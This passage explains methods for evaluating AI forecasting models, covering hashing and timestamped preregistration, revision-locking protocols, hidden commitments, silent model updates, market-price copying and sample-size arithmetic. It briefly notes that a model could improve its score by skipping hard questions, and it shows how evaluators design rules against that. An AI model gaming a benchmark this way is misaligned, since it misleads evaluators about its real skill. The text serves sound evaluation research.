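Benchmarks need a rule for missing answers because the questions a model fails to answer may not be representative. In LLM-SoccerArena, 206 of the main panel's 8,736 forecasts needed repair, and all were repaired. An eighth model, Claude Fable 5, returned errors for 668 of its 1,248 requests, so LLM-SoccerArena left it out of the main comparison. ForecastBench fills gaps with 50% and requires forecasts for 95% of questions. Without that requirement, a model could improve its results by skipping hard questions on which it would score worse than 0.25,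 the score for a 50% forecast.

In their replay system, Ma and colleagues also record the settings of the software around the model. These include a hash of the prompt for the model that screens search results and a rule for what happens if screening fails.

### Hashing and timestamping

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

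Nakayashiki used hashes in October 2026 to register the study of whether lessons from luck influence an agent's next decision. The procedure had six steps:

1. Nakayashiki froze a package of 74 files containing the plan, the prompts, the invented tasks and the code for the analysis.
2. A manifest listed the SHA-256 hash of each file. Anyone who changed a file would also have to change the manifest, and so the manifest's own hash.
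3. The package went onto Zenodo, a public research archive, where Nakayashiki confirmed at 04:03 UTC on 9 October that anyone could read it.
4. A free service called OpenTimestamps tied the manifest's hash to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. The block has a time of 04:23.
5. The program that ran the experiment refused to call any model until it had checked the manifest, the Bitcoin record and the public files.
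6. After the run, a second manifest covered 123,907 files of results. Its block has a time of 11:33, and the registered analysis then read the results once.

A reader can download the package, recompute the hashes and follow them to the Bitcoin block. This proves that the plan existed by about 04:23 and the results by about 11:33. Block times can be wrong by an hour or two, so an evaluator should not lock a forecast minutes before an outcome.

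A timestamp doesn't show who wrote a file, how long it had existed or whether the author had made other versions. It also doesn't show that a model gave the recorded answers. Nakayashiki disclosed five development runs that had shaped the design, but another researcher could have timestamped the same package without disclosing them.

A timestamp doesn't ensure that the plan is followed. Nakayashiki's plan required an independent recalculation before any report, but the first tables were generated before the recalculation. Nakayashiki reported this deviation and regenerated the tables after the recalculation, which matched the original calculation on all 3,480 numbers compared.

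That study used invented tasks, so the main risk was that the researcher would adjust the analysis after seeing the answers. For a forecast, the timestamp must also come before the outcome. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) timestamped a plan for testing models that forecast the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, and only then ran the models. But the forecasts covered hours in October whose values were already on record. Nicolaysen therefore says that this part was not a live evaluation, and relies on the models' earlier release dates to rule out memory of the outcomes.

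Publishing only the hash of a forecast such as "30%" would not keep it secret until the deadline, because anyone could hash all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) solve this with a salt, a long random secret that each agent adds to its forecasts before hashing them. The agent publishes the hash before the deadline and reveals the forecasts and the salt afterwards. A program on a public blockchain then checks them against the hash.

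### Locking a revision

To study revisions, the evaluator has to lock two forecasts and the news that came between them. Suppose that the evaluator of the budget bill had started in March instead of November, with a model that was available at the time. The protocol could run as follows:

1. Before asking anything, the evaluator registers the rules above, a rule for choosing the news item and the number of sessions. The rule might be to use the national news agency's first report on the committee's vote.
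2. On 1 March, the evaluator asks for a forecast in five fresh sessions with search turned off, then hashes and timestamps all five answers.
3. On 11 March, the evaluator saves the full text of the news item, with its address and the time of retrieval, and timestamps this evidence packet before any model reads it.
4. On the same day, five fresh sessions receive the question and the packet, but not the earlier forecasts.
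5. Five more fresh sessions receive the same question and date without the packet. These are the control.
6. The evaluator timestamps both sets of answers immediately, months before the vote, and publishes everything after the bill passes or fails.

The answers might look like this:

| Forecast | Five answers (%) | Average | Brier score if the bill passes | Brier score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
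| 1 March | 27, 29, 30, 31, 33 | 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 11 March, without the news | 29, 32, 33, 34, 37 | 33% | 0.449 | 0.109 |
| 11 March, with the news | 54, 57, 58, 59, 62 | 58% | 0.176 | 0.336 |

The probability rose by 28 points, but 3 of those points appeared even without the news, so the news item's estimated effect is 25 points. Moving from 33% to 58% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If the evaluator thinks the committee's approval warrants a ratio between 2 and 3, the forecast should be between 50% and 60%, so 58% is reasonable.

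If the average had been 73%, the model would have appeared to give the committee far too much weight. But memory of the vote in June could not have explained this, because the vote had not happened yet. The model might have revised its probability too far, or it might have used legitimate information about the parliament that the evaluator lacked.

The last two columns show why a single outcome can't show whether the revision was good. The same revision appears to have improved the score by 0.273 if the bill passes and worsened it by 0.228 if the bill fails.

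LLM-SoccerArena comes close to this protocol, because its models made forecasts at three times, both with and without web search. The forecasts changed little without search, but with it the average Brier score improved by 0.0054 between the start of a stage and the day before a match, and by another 0.0021 over the final day. These gains are small on a scale from 0 to 2, and they reflect both the value of the news and each model's success in finding it, since the models did not share a sealed packet.

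### Forecasts that stay sealed

A dishonest forecaster can lock many forecasts and reveal only the best. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who timestamps all of them will have one perfect set and a genuine proof that it predates the outcomes. Similarly, an evaluator of revisions could lock 50 evidence packets and publish only the ten after which the model behaved sensibly.

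Forecasters can hide bad predictions by never opening the commitments that contain them. The remedy is to announce the number of forecasts in advance, list every commitment in one public place and score the unopened ones. Scoring these as 50% forecasts may be too lenient, because a forecaster would still benefit from hiding a 95% forecast for an event that didn't happen. Giving them the worst possible score removes that incentive.

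Foresight Arena keeps a public record that an agent can't delete. But any blockchain address can enter, so a developer could run 20 agents and advertise the winner. If none of them were more skilled than the market and their results were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one beat the market at the usual 5% significance level.

Large leaderboards have the same problem even when no one is dishonest. *The copier line* tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price supplied with each question. After correcting for the number of tests, it found 442 entries significantly worse than the price and none significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, an AI system from Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Luck alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that might have been as good as the price. But other people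 had singled out those two entries beforehand, so luck is a less convincing explanation for them than for winners picked from the whole list.

### Changes that a lock can't prevent

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Nakayashiki's program stopped if a response came from an unexpected model or provider, but it could check only the label on the response. In the budget example, an unannounced update between 1 and 11 March could explain the 3-point rise in the control. Comparing the two forecasts made on 11 March largely avoids this problem. For longer gaps, an evaluator can repeat a fixed set of unrelated questions at both dates and look for a general shift. The risk is lower for models with downloadable weights. Nicolaysen recorded the exact revision of each one, so others can run the same model.

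Even a live, correctly timestamped forecast shows little skill if the outcome was already practically certain, for example because every party had announced its vote. The evaluator should therefore set the deadline before the answer is likely to become public, not just before the formal resolution. Tao and colleagues stop collecting evidence when the event starts, if that comes before the deadline and the settlement. They also exclude markets initially priced below 10% or above 90%. On ForecastBench, by contrast, half of the market questions are priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%.

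Agents can also score well by reacting quickly to news rather than by showing better judgment. Foresight Arena's agents did best on cryptocurrency markets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute this to the schedule, which lets agents read breaking news in the last ten minutes before the deadline, perhaps before the market has fully reacted.

A model making live forecasts can still copy the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price in the prompt. Their median index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. In a revision study, the price can leak the news into the control prompt, because traders on 11 March already know how the committee voted. The evaluator should therefore remove prices from both prompts. Prophet Arena does not remove them.

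### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02. The number of questions depends on how much the difference varies from one question to the next. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive this variance for two forecasts, b and p, of an event with a true probability of q. If X is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, the difference between the two scores is

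(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)X

Only X is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

They assume events with even odds (q = 0.5) and forecasts that differ by 15 points. The variance is then 0.0225, which means a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the required number is

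n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance ÷ difference²

which gives 6.18 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0004, or about 350 questions. A two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which forecaster is better, replaces 1.645 with 1.960 and needs about 440.

The result is sensitive to the 15 points:

| Typical gap between the forecasts | Variance | Questions, one-sided test | Questions, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 350 | 440 |
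| 20 points | 0.0400 | 620 | 790 |
| 25 points | 0.0625 | 970 | 1,230 |
| 30 points | 0.0900 | 1,390 | 1,770 |

In the budget example, the forecasts with and without the news differ by 25 points. Detecting an average improvement of 0.02 from such large revisions would take nearly 1,000 questions. But if the revisions were well calibrated, the expected improvement would be the squared gap, 0.0625, and about 100 questions would be enough.

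Observed results vary less than these assumptions suggest. Foresight Arena's best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the market by 0.0049 over about 350 questions, with a standard error of 0.0036. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 per question, which is probably this low because the agent stayed close to the market price. With so little variation, a difference of 0.02 would be easy to detect, but a forecaster that close to the price is unlikely to achieve it. Confirming an advantage of 0.005 would take about 1,100 questions.

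In LLM-SoccerArena, web search improved the Brier score by 0.0228 (95% confidence interval 0.0044 to 0.0403). That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the per-match difference, so a two-sided test would need about 170 matches to detect a difference of 0.02. But each match's difference was averaged over seven models and two prompts, which reduces the noise. None of the 21 pairs of individual models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

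All these calculations treat questions as independent. Prophet Arena's 1,367 resolved events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event, and many of these resolve together because, for example, only one team can win a championship. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs 2.2 times as many questions, or about 770 instead of 350.

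Questions also take time to resolve. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. An evaluator should therefore calculate the smallest detectable difference before collecting forecasts and promise not to interpret smaller differences. Nicolaysen did this with only 14 daily starting points for forecasts. The new models' average errors were 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points lower than the older methods', but the registered detection limit was about 3 points, so Nicolaysen reported the result as "not determined".
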